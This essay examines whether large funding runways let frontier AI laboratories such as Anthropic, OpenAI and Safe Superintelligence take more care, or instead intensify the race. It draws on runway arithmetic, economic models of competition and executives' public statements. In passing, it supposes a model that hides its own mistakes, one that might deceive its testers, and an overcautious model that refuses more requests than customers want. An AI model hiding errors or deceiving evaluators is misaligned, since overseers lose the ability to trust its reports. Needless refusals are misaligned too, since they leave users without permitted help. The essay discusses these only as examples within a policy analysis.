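# Could Abundant Capital Calm the Frontier AI Race?

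## What a long funding runway is and why it might matter for safety

A funding runway is how long an organisation can keep spending at its current net rate before it runs out of cash. The term comes from start-up finance, where a young company usually spends more than it earns and has to become profitable or raise more before its investors' money runs out. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the same position on a much larger scale. They pay for chips, electricity and researchers well before they know what the resulting products will earn, and they need outside money to cover the gap.

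Such a company is usually called a frontier laboratory, meaning one that trains AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all frontier laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic raise their money from outside investors. The idea of a runway fits Google DeepMind less well because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and can draw on the profits of an advertising business.

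Safety work at a frontier laboratory includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, and finding out whether it reliably does what its developers intend. All of this costs money, and much of it takes time. Some people therefore argue that a laboratory's funding affects how careful it can be, because a company with years of money in hand can hold a model back for more tests, which a company that may soon miss payroll perhaps can't do. Others reply that the pressure to hurry comes mainly from rivals, and that more money doesn't remove them and may even attract new ones. Much of this disagreement depends on terms that people use loosely, so it helps to define them first.

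### How to calculate a runway

The calculation is a single division:

> runway in months = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly revenue)

The amount in brackets is net spending, which investors often call "burn". Runway in this sense doesn't apply to a company that earns more than it spends, because its cash doesn't run out.

Two hypothetical laboratories each spend $3bn a month and earn $1bn, so each loses $2bn a month. At that rate, the one holding $24bn has a runway of 12 months, and the one holding $6bn has 3 months.

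Now suppose that engineers at both laboratories find a fault in a new model, such as a tendency to hide its own mistakes, and want three months to fix it before release. During the delay, customers switch to other products, which halves revenue to $0.5bn a month and raises net spending to $2.5bn a month.

| | Rich laboratory | Poor laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash at the start | $24bn | $6bn |
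| Runway without the delay | 12 months | 3 months |
| Cash needed to get through the delay | $7.5bn | $7.5bn |
| Cash when the delay ends | $16.5bn | None |
| Total runway with the delay | 11.25 months | 2.4 months |

The rich laboratory has $16.5bn left after the delay. At the old burn rate of $2bn a month, that lasts another 8.25 months, for a total of 11.25 months including the delay. The delay cost it $1.5bn of revenue, or about three weeks of runway. The poor laboratory runs out of cash after 2.4 months, about 18 days before the fix is ready.

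The poor laboratory was going to run out of money after three months anyway, and the delay brings that forward by less than three weeks. The delay has a larger effect on fundraising, because the laboratory has to ask investors for money while its revenue is down by half and its new model is unreleased with a known fault, rather than with a new product on sale and its revenue intact. It needs only another $1.5bn to reach the end of the three months, which is not much for an investor who believes in the company. Whether it can afford to be careful therefore depends a lot on whether investors see the delay as prudence or failure, and on how willing they are to lend or invest that month.

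That willingness can change quickly. In November 2026 a narrow majority of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big builders of AI data centres to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). The question was about the technology companies that own the data centres, and a cut by one of them wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from funding a laboratory. Still, a laboratory that plans to raise billions more the following spring depends on what investors will think by then.

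The formula also assumes fixed spending, but laboratories change how much they spend. If the rich laboratory responded to having $24bn by doubling its spending to $6bn a month, and revenue stayed at $1bn a month, its runway would drop from 12 months to 4.8. A record fundraising round is therefore weak evidence of a long runway if we don't know how the company plans to use the money.

### Slack and the safety tax

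Slack is money, staff or computing power beyond what an organisation needs to keep going and meet its obligations. A laboratory can have a long calculated runway but very little slack. Suppose the rich laboratory has signed a purchase commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years whether or not revenue arrives. The contract requires $20bn of new payments next year. The formula uses only present spending, so it still gives 12 months, even though the laboratory has already committed most of its cash.

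A laboratory can also lack slack when it has plenty of money, because it can expand safety work only as fast as it can get people and chips. It may have cash for a large safety experiment but no free chips to run it on, because every chip is serving customers or training the next model. It may be able to pay for twenty more security engineers but need a year to hire them.

The safety tax is the extra cost, in money, time or performance, of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and define it as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that is not. In the example, the tax is three months of waiting and $1.5bn of lost revenue. Elsewhere it might be chips used for safety tests instead of training, or a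 cautious model that refuses more requests than customers would like.

Some safety work carries no tax. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless the cars were both capable and safe. Such a company does the safety work for commercial reasons, so it matters little whether the company is rich or poor. At the other extreme, neither of the two imaginary laboratories could carry out a fix that took five years.

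Extra cash can change the decision only for delays that the rich laboratory can survive and the poor one cannot. At $2.5bn a month, the poor laboratory can survive a delay of up to 2.4 months and the rich one up to 9.6 months. The extra $18bn therefore adds very little safety if most useful safety measures take a few weeks, but it could be decisive if they take half a year and the rich laboratory is willing to wait.

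### Survival pressure and competitive pressure

A laboratory is racing when it develops faster, or with less care, than it would choose to if its rivals were not doing the same. A laboratory that moves quickly because its managers think the product will cure diseases is not racing if it would move just as quickly without rivals. Nobody can observe how a laboratory would behave without rivals, so any claim that it is racing is partly a guess.

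A laboratory might cut a delay short because it could run out of money (survival pressure) or because a rival could overtake it (competitive pressure). It can face competitive pressure no matter how much money it has.

The poor laboratory is under survival pressure and may start gambling for resurrection, which means taking a bad bet because failure is already likely and only a large win would save the firm. If it has a few weeks of cash left and no investor in view, its owners stand to lose everything by waiting. Releasing the faulty model might attract investors again, and if the release goes badly, the owners are hardly worse off. Other people may be much worse off, but the owners don't bear that harm.

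The rich laboratory has no such excuse, but it might still refuse the delay. Suppose a rival releases a comparable model during the three months, and half of the monthly revenue that the rich laboratory lost never comes back. Its revenue then settles at $0.75bn a month instead of $1bn, and its $16.5bn lasts another 7.3 months, for a total runway of 10.3 months. It is still nowhere near bankruptcy, but it has lost a quarter of its revenue and possibly its lead, which its managers may believe brings the best researchers or a say in how everyone else builds the technology. A further $24bn would lengthen the runway but would not bring the lost customers back.

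One way to measure competitive pressure is the discount rate, which is how much less a gain is worth for each month or year it is delayed. If a company's managers think a new model loses 5% of its value to them each month they wait, a three-month delay reduces that value by about 14%. The result is the same whether the company has $24bn or $240bn in the bank.

A thought experiment separates the two pressures. Suppose a laboratory receives a very large sum of money and nothing changes for its rivals. If it now agrees to the three-month delay, survival pressure was the obstacle. If it still refuses, the obstacle was competitive pressure, and the money has not improved safety on that occasion. People who think abundant capital would calm the race mostly expect the first result, while their critics mostly expect the second.

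In practice, the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate, because one can turn into the other. Investors like to back leaders, so a laboratory that falls behind may soon run short of cash. Its managers could sincerely say they fear running out of money, even though their underlying fear is of a rival's next release. The clearest cases are probably laboratories inside large, profitable companies. Google DeepMind is in little danger of bankruptcy as long as Alphabet wants to keep it, so if it hurries, fear of running out of cash is unlikely to be the reason.

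### Three meanings of abundant capital

"Abundant capital" can describe at least three situations, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

Abundant capital can mean that one laboratory has more money than its rivals, as in the example. That laboratory can then afford to spend three months repairing its model. How much the public benefits depends partly on whether the poorer laboratory releases its own faulty model during those months.

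Abundant capital can also mean that all laboratories have more money. If the poorer laboratory receives another $18bn, both hold $24bn. Both can then pay for the delay, and neither has a reason to gamble for resurrection. But neither has a financial advantage over the other, and a laboratory that waits while its rival doesn't can still lose its customers.

Abundant capital can instead mean that anyone who wants to enter can raise money cheaply. A third company that did not exist a year ago might then raise $24bn, hire engineers away from the first two and start training its own model. The older laboratories may have runways as long as before, but they also have another rival to watch, and perhaps several more on the way.

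Some theory supports treating these cases separately. In a formal model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power for every competitor can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on how quickly safety gets harder as systems improve, while a large enough subsidy to a single competitor makes a disaster very unlikely. The model does not let competitors enter or leave the race, so it can't be used to predict what happens when newcomers can raise money easily.

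The AI industry of 2026 has something of all three. Investors put a record $698bn into venture deals worldwide in the first nine months of the year, and about a third of it went to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CB Insights data in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). That puts the two laboratories far ahead of most of the field in funding, but not far ahead of each other, and each probably worries more about the other than about anyone else.

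The largest technology companies are spending on a similar scale. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and finds that they plan $720–740bn of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres and the machines inside them. Adding this to the venture total would count some money twice, because laboratories use investors' money to rent computing power from some of these companies. The data centres also serve many customers besides frontier laboratories.

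Newcomers are getting money too. Companies founded in 2022 or later received half of all venture capital invested in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Many of those companies make robots, rockets or chips and will never train a frontier model. But Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised one of the quarter's largest rounds.

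According to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), the money is going to a small group of companies that can attract enormous rounds, and most start-ups are not finding it easier to raise. This doesn't support the conclusion that anyone with a plan can now join the frontier. Money seems to be easy to raise for a famous researcher who proposes to build a frontier model and about as hard to get as before for most other founders. For the laboratories already at the frontier, the potential competitors who matter are the famous researchers.

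## The case that abundant capital calms the race

No laboratory seems to have set out in full why plentiful money would make it safer, but several have stated parts of the argument. The parts fit together into five steps:

1. Laboratories cut corners partly because they may run out of money.
2. A laboratory with a long runway doesn't have that motive.
3. Slack pays for safety staff, for computing power to run safety experiments, and for research by outsiders.
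4. A careful laboratory has to be at the frontier to study the most capable models and to influence how other companies behave, and only very large sums keep it there.
5. Without the money, it has to release models early, accept bad terms from whoever will fund it, or leave the field to less careful rivals.

The first three steps apply to any laboratory, whatever its managers are like. The last two apply only to one that is more careful than its rivals, so they are a reason to fund that laboratory and not the whole industry. These reasons can conflict. If investors give every laboratory more money, none has to fear bankruptcy, but the careful one then needs even more to keep up.

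### Why a laboratory short of cash might not wait

Executives have little to gain from announcing that they would cut corners if money ran short, so the first step usually goes without saying. The reasoning is simple enough to write down, though. In the earlier example, a fault in a new model took three months to fix. A laboratory that cares only about its own finances should wait if

> p × L > c + q × V

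where p is the probability that the faulty model causes a serious accident, L is what the accident would cost the company, c is the revenue that the company loses by waiting, q is the probability that it runs out of cash during the delay and can't raise more, and V is what the company is worth to its owners.

Let c be the $1.5bn of revenue lost in that example. If p is 5% and L is $60bn, releasing the model carries an expected loss of $3bn. A rich laboratory, for which q is zero, would lose only $1.5bn by waiting, so it waits. If V is $100bn, a poor laboratory with a 30% chance of going under has an expected loss of $31.5bn from waiting, so it releases the model. The two laboratories have the same fault and equally selfish managers, and differ only in how much money they have.

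A long runway helps here only by reducing q. If a rival released a model during the delay and took customers away for good, c would rise, and once c passed $3bn the rich laboratory would stop waiting too. So the first two steps are strongest where laboratories are in real danger of closing and would lose few customers by delaying a few months.

If the argument is right, laboratories should test their models least when their cash is lowest, and hold them back longest in the months after a large fundraising round. In AI, it would be hard to tell whether funding caused that pattern, because investors give the most money to laboratories that are already ahead, and a laboratory with a comfortable lead might slow down anyway. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at Berkeley, says in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put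 humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that "they felt they were leading the pack" at the time.

### What Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have promised

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He said it would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the listing had put it in a stronger financial position, which "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

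Anthropic's financial position was certainly stronger. NPR puts its share sale at a record $81.3bn and a separate private placement at another $26bn. Existing holders sold some of the shares, so Anthropic received about $79.4bn from the sale, according to Hindustan Times. With the placement, it raised roughly $105bn in a few days. That is more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, which was $33.24bn according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

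Amodei's two claims are not fully consistent. If Anthropic would take as long as necessary whatever its finances, the extra money changes nothing, so the money can strengthen its resolve only if that resolve already depended partly on money. This is probably true of any company, and it supports the argument that abundant capital calms the race. But Amodei made the promise at a ceremony to celebrate a share sale, and the company gives up nothing by keeping it until a delay hurts the share price.

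The setting might still matter, because people who heard about possible delays before buying shares have less reason to feel cheated if one happens. Amodei had also brought up safety six days earlier at a JPMorgan investor event, where he called Anthropic "very paranoid" about it, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*.

His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave a reason for the listing unrelated to safety, saying it was partly a way to let more people invest in AI, Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives* reports.

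The next time Anthropic finds a serious fault in a finished model will be a fair test of whether the money has helped. If it has, the company should wait longer to release the model than it did with comparable faults found before the listing, even when a rival is about to release something similar.

Safe Superintelligence made a more radical promise in June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and his two co-founders launched it to build a safe AI system that far exceeds human abilities. The company said in its launch statement that it would have "one goal and one product" and that its business model would keep its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the first product would be the safe superintelligence itself and that the company "will not do anything else up until then", as quoted by Global Village Space.

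Hetzner (2024), covering the launch for *Fortune*, noted that the founders hadn't explained how they would cover the company's costs. Investors have covered them so far. The company raised $1bn within four months, and a $5bn investment from Nvidia later took its reported total to $8bn, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

SSI seems to have kept to its plan, at least in that it has sold nothing. In August, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported that after two years the company had no product, revenue or published research. The same month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported talk of investors pressing the company for a product, and one investor expected a first model within days. No release seems to have followed in the next few months. If the company starts selling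 an ordinary language model, it will have dropped the plan that Sutskever described to Bloomberg.

Enough money can therefore free a laboratory from product launches for at least two years. Outsiders cannot judge whether Safe Superintelligence has spent that time on safety, because it publishes nothing. Its founders said at the launch that they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so they never promised to go slowly.

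### What slack could pay for

A laboratory that doesn't fear bankruptcy still has to choose to spend its spare money on safety. The idea that it might do so draws on a much older theory of how companies behave.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March treated a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom has to get enough out of it to stay. They defined organisational slack as the difference between the resources a company has and the payments it must make to hold the coalition together. Slack builds up in good years and cushions the company in bad ones. It also pays for projects that managers would turn down if money were tight, often because one department wants them and nobody else has a pressing reason to object.

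L. J. Bourgeois developed the idea in *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), describing slack as a cushion that lets an organisation adapt to internal or external pressure and try new strategies. It gives people a reason to stay, makes disputes over resources easier to settle, and protects everyday work from disruption.

The point about quarrels probably matters most for a frontier laboratory. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 7,000 to serve customers and 3,000 to train its next model. A safety team that wants 1,000 chips for an experiment has to take them from another team. If the laboratory buys 2,000 more and everyone else's needs stay the same, the safety team can have its chips without anyone else losing any. But the team training the next model could probably use all 2,000. Cyert and March's examples of slack included higher dividends than shareholders required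 and comforts for executives, so they didn't assume that spare money would go to worthy projects.

Amodei has made something close to a slack argument. In a CNBC interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he compared AI development to driving. He said developers who used to go at 60 miles an hour could now go at 200, largely because AI models help to build their successors. Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 instead, which is still 50% faster than before, and use what he called the "surplus" to build its models properly. He meant surplus speed rather than money, although money buys the chips that make that speed possible.

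Some safety work needs no slack because customers want it, as with self-driving cars. Amodei made a similar claim for Anthropic, telling the JPMorgan audience that its choice to focus on business customers "was synergistic with our focus on safety", The Standard reports. Slack is more useful for work that no customer pays for, such as studying how a much more capable model might deceive its testers, or paying outsiders to look for faults the company would rather not hear about.

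If slack works this way, safety teams and grants to outsiders should grow after a laboratory raises money and shrink when it has to economise. More safety staff would be weak evidence by itself, since most departments grow at a company that has just raised $100bn. A rise in safety's share of staff and chips would be stronger evidence.

### Why a careful laboratory would want to be at the frontier

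A company that worries about dangerous AI has to explain why it builds the most capable AI it can. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest explanation, arguing that good safety research needs the largest models.

Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on large models. Some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers couldn't study them in much weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written set of principles. Researchers want their methods to work on future systems, so they need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them would produce convincing evidence of it.

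Anthropic admitted that this left it with a difficult trade-off. Safety research on frontier models can speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, but too much caution could leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Its example was the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

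That example complicates the rest of the argument, because in 2022 Anthropic had a tiny fraction of the money it has now. Holding a model back may have been easier then, before ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot. Still, the example suggests that a laboratory's priorities can matter more than its cash.

Safety researchers can study a frontier model without owning one if its developer gives them access. The Los Angeles Times notes that Amodei has championed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories. But outsiders depend on the developer's goodwill, and they don't decide how to train the next model. A company that wants to make those decisions needs its own models, which have become very expensive. In 2023 Anthropic could still write that training a frontier system cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider.

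Sutskever is betting that a laboratory can reach the frontier with less capital. According to 机器之心, he sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when laboratories made great leaps by adding data and computing power, and thinks AI is now returning to an age of research. His company is one of a group of young research laboratories, and Singh reports that 29 of them have raised a combined $23bn. That is less than a quarter of what Anthropic raised in November alone. If one of them reaches the frontier, it will be hard to argue that a careful laboratory needs very large sums to stay there.

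The other reason to be at the frontier is to influence other companies. Amodei hopes that if a safety-minded company succeeds commercially, others will copy it in what he calls a "race to the top", as Business Today reports. He added in the same speech that this works best when someone leads from the front, according to Europa Press' *Dario Amodei proclama la "obsesión" por la seguridad y el interés público*. Other companies would presumably not copy a careful laboratory that had few customers and an outdated model.

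Competitors do seem to copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic wrote a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have before it develops or releases more capable models, and many companies modelled their own frameworks on it. The research organisation GovAI made this point in a warning about Anthropic's later changes to the policy, which the Substack essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes. Anthropic has since turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and other companies could copy that too. Anthropic published the first version of the policy in 2023, long before it had anything like its present wealth, so it can't have needed $100bn to be influential.

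If funding gives a laboratory influence by keeping it at the frontier, rivals should copy its safety practices more often when it leads than when it trails. They should also copy the expensive practices. A rival that publishes a similar policy document but doesn't pay for similar tests has copied only a small part of the laboratory's safety work.

### What happens to a careful laboratory without money

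A careful laboratory that runs short of cash may have to release a model before it is ready, for the reasons in the formula above. It may also have to accept terms it dislikes. Before the listing, Anthropic relied partly on Google and Amazon, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that a share sale would reduce that reliance. A laboratory with thousands of shareholders can resist one who wants a faster release more easily than it could resist a single main backer, though perhaps not if all the shareholders want it.

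Customers can set terms as well. Early in 2026, Anthropic resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the US government designated it a supply chain risk in response, according to NPR. A company that needed the Pentagon's money to pay its staff would have found it much harder to resist. If a shortage of money generally has this effect, poorer laboratories are likely to give investors and customers more say over what they release and to whom.

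The remaining possibility is that the careful laboratory gives up or falls far behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's revised policy rests on the same reasoning, that a laboratory which pauses alone leaves the frontier to the developers with the weakest protections. Kaplan was defending a change to Anthropic's safety commitments, but the reasoning also applies to a laboratory that falls behind because it can't pay for chips.

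The public is worse off if the failed laboratory's customers and researchers move to a company that tests less. But if the failure leaves the leader with one less rival to worry about, the leader might take more time, and the public could benefit. We could tell which happens by checking whether the remaining laboratories shorten or lengthen their testing after a careful rival drops back.

More than one laboratory claims to be the careful one. Anthropic presents itself as careful, but a coalition of AI researchers and industry figures has accused it of stepping back from its safety commitments, as Mint reports. OpenAI can also claim caution, because it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. If the managers of every laboratory believe theirs is the careful one, they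 can all use the last two steps of the argument to justify raising as much money as possible, and an investor who accepts the argument still has to decide which of them to believe.

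## The case that abundant capital speeds the race or changes little

Some critics of the calming argument think money makes the race faster and more crowded. Others think laboratories race for reasons that have little to do with money, and would go about as fast rich or poor. A few would welcome a crash, because poorer companies might be easier to regulate.

### More money buys more computing power

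Capital can speed the race most directly by buying chips. Laboratories spend much of what they raise on computing power, and models built with more of it tend to be more capable.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how closely the two move together. They measured capability by "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this doubled about every seven months. In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used to train a model and on the quality of its algorithms, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve the algorithms. If everything grows steadily, the result is simple:

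> growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows at half its old rate, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

In 2025, OpenAI projected that its computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028. On those figures, a system that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A system that succeeds 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

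The dates are now outdated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. If growth in computing power didn't accelerate to match, something besides money has been speeding up progress.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that chips rather than researchers limit progress. They tested part of their model on two families of AI models, each using the same algorithms at several sizes. The results roughly matched the pattern they expected, but they don't call the evidence decisive. If AI systems can improve their successors without many more chips, a laboratory could speed up on a fixed budget.

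Faster progress leaves less time for safety research to catch up, even when it doesn't come from racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of disaster only if enough companies are competing, and lowers it if there are few.

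### Money keeps rivals in the race and brings in new ones

In a war of attrition, each side pays to stay in and the last one left takes the prize. Suppose three laboratories each lose $2bn a month and hold $12bn, $24bn and $36bn. Without new money, the poorest drops out after 6 months and the next after 12, and the survivor can then slow down. If investors give each of them another $24bn, all three compete for 18 months instead of 6, and the richest has at least one rival for 24 months instead of 12. The money removes any immediate danger of bankruptcy, but it also prolongs the race.

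Some evidence from the drug industry suggests that cash works this way. In *Cash Breeds Success*, Schroth and Szalay (2010) studied races for American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. A company was more likely to win if it had more cash, and less likely if its rivals had more, after allowing for its technology and its record of winning patents.

Their explanation is that a company that needs outside money has to promise investors part of the winnings, which gives it less reason to work hard. If its rivals are working hard enough, no deal makes sense for both the company and its investors, so the company drops out. A richer company needs less outside money, so it can face stronger rivals before dropping out. But a drug patent has a single winner, while several AI laboratories can sell models at once. A laboratory that has enough money to stay in the race for two years also doesn't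 have to hurry during that time.

Cheap money also funds companies that wouldn't otherwise exist. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) provides the best evidence. It followed 12,285 American start-ups that got their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and compared those funded in busy quarters, when investors were backing many other companies, with those funded in quiet ones.

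Going from a fairly quiet quarter for investment (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised a start-up's chance of failure from 20% to 35%. But among start-ups that reached the stock market, those from busy quarters were worth about $54m more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Investors seem to have been taking bigger risks rather than simply becoming careless, because carelessness should have made the successes smaller too.

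An exciting new technology could explain this by itself, because it would attract money and also be risky. To rule that out, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, largely with borrowed money. Pension funds and university endowments tend to invest in buyout and venture funds together, so when buyout funds do well, start-ups get more money for reasons unrelated to their ideas. The effect was larger with this method. The same investors also changed what they backed as the market heated up, most clearly among the most experienced. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", and more radical projects get money as well.

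This helps to explain how Safe Superintelligence could raise $8bn without a product. It is very weak evidence of whether such a company will be careful, because "risky" here means likely to lose the investors' money. Funding such companies matters for safety because it adds rivals, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each additional company pushes the others to spend more on speed.

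Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also theorize that investors switch to less innovative companies when money looks likely to run short. So scarcity might make investors more cautious even if it makes a failing laboratory more reckless.

### Managers with spare cash tend to expand

The calming argument depends on managers spending some of their slack on safety. The economist Michael Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave reasons to expect otherwise. (He is not the Jensen who co-wrote *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.) He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company funds every project that is worth more than it costs, once future returns are discounted at the company's cost of capital. Shareholders would usually do better if the company paid them this cash. Managers would often rather keep it, because a bigger company gives them more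 power, pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates jobs they can promote people into.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left the big companies with a lot of cash just as the industry needed to shrink. They kept drilling, and estimates of the return ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought companies they had little idea how to run. Mobil went into retailing and Exxon into office equipment.

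If AI managers behave the same way, most of their spare billions will go into larger models and more data centres. But Jensen wrote that the problem matters less for fast-growing companies that have plenty of profitable projects and no free cash flow. Those companies have to keep going back to investors, who can inspect their plans each time. OpenAI and Anthropic look much more like those companies than like Exxon in 1980, although Anthropic raised $105bn in a few days, which must delay its next inspection.

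The theory fits the technology giants better. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a question posted to an online forum, describes the core businesses of Google and Microsoft as "cash cows" that let their chief executives spend freely on AI. *Google, the sleeping AI giant, awakens* (Axios, 2025) reports that the top AI executives Axios asked all named Google as the American rival they feared most, and gives Google's lucrative income as one reason. Google's wealth therefore adds to the competitive pressure on the other laboratories.

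Investors could also make things worse by funding careless laboratories. An investor who cares only about returns might prefer a laboratory that avoids the safety tax and takes profitable contracts that a careful one would refuse. New safety research could widen the gap between careful and careless laboratories, because the careful ones would adopt the resulting methods and slow down while the careless ones ignored them. The careless laboratories would then pull ahead and attract still more money.

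So far this doesn't seem to have happened. Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful lab, has just completed a record share sale. Its investors may think caution is good for business, or they may not think the company is cautious enough to cost them much.

### Laboratories may race whether they are rich or poor

All of these routes assume that money strongly affects how laboratories behave. It may not if they are racing because the prize is very large or because they fear who else would win it.

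Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify this. In his model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives first, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have. When they race, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research.

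Gan then works out why the three laboratories hurry. He sets the discount rate, which represents ordinary impatience, at 0.25% a month. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest, and this triples the effect of impatience to 0.75%. With no other pressure, a laboratory would accept another month's delay whenever it cut the total danger by more than 0.75%. (Gan measures danger as the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, which isn't quite a probability.) At racing speed, another month would cut the danger by 8.3%, but the laboratories still don't wait. In the model, the contest for the prize must account for the difference, which is about nine-tenths of the 8.3%.

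A long runway might make managers more patient. On these numbers that would hardly matter, since they weren't very impatient to begin with.

However, Gan didn't measure how strongly real laboratories want the prize. He assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research and then set the pull of the prize high enough to make them do it. His laboratories can't go bankrupt, so if real ones hurry partly because they might, the model would put that down to the prize as well. The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If the chance is 25%, it explains 44%. (Both figures are averages, because the answer changes with whether the contest or the shared danger comes out of the model first.)

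*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a starker explanation. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost a laboratory D, whether or not that laboratory races. Then

> benefit of racing = (gain from racing − pD) − (gain from waiting − pD)

and the two pD terms cancel. The laboratory races if the gain from racing is larger, no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, made a similar point to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where she teaches. If companies will suffer from a disaster anyway, she said, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

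The terms cancel only if one laboratory's restraint leaves p unchanged. That might be roughly true of a small laboratory far behind, but it is much less plausible for one of the two or three leaders. In Gan's model, each laboratory's speed adds to the danger.

Fear that a careless rival will win can make a laboratory race just as wanting to win can. Laboratories that see themselves as careful already use that fear to justify being at the frontier, and another $20bn won't change their opinion of their rivals.

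Money can't be entirely secondary, because a company that can't pay for chips can't race at all. The claim that it is secondary is more convincing for laboratories that already have enough money to compete. For them, the question is what another $20bn would change.

### Could a crash make AI safer?

Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, sees scarce capital as an opportunity to restrain AI. He is helping campaigners prepare for a crash, which he thinks would weaken the laboratories politically. Their executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes already have complaints about AI. Together they might win measures that richer companies could have blocked, such as limits on computing power, limits on the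 use of people's data, or liability for harm.

When Remmelt wrote this in April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5bn a year, and he thought the bubble would most likely burst by 2027. Investors have since given both companies far more money, but the boom hasn't produced enforceable limits. Gan points out that the accord six leading AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no penalties and doesn't restrict speed. This fits Remmelt's view that rich companies are hard to regulate, but it isn't evidence that poorer companies would be easier to regulate.

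Several readers replied that the laboratories would survive:

- One pointed out that they can cut spending on training quickly, while the owners of data centres need years of customers to recover their costs. A crash would therefore hurt the owners most and leave a glut of cheap computing power.
- Another expected bigger companies to buy any laboratory that failed, and its researchers to carry on elsewhere.
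- A third noted that Google has plenty of money of its own, and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic.

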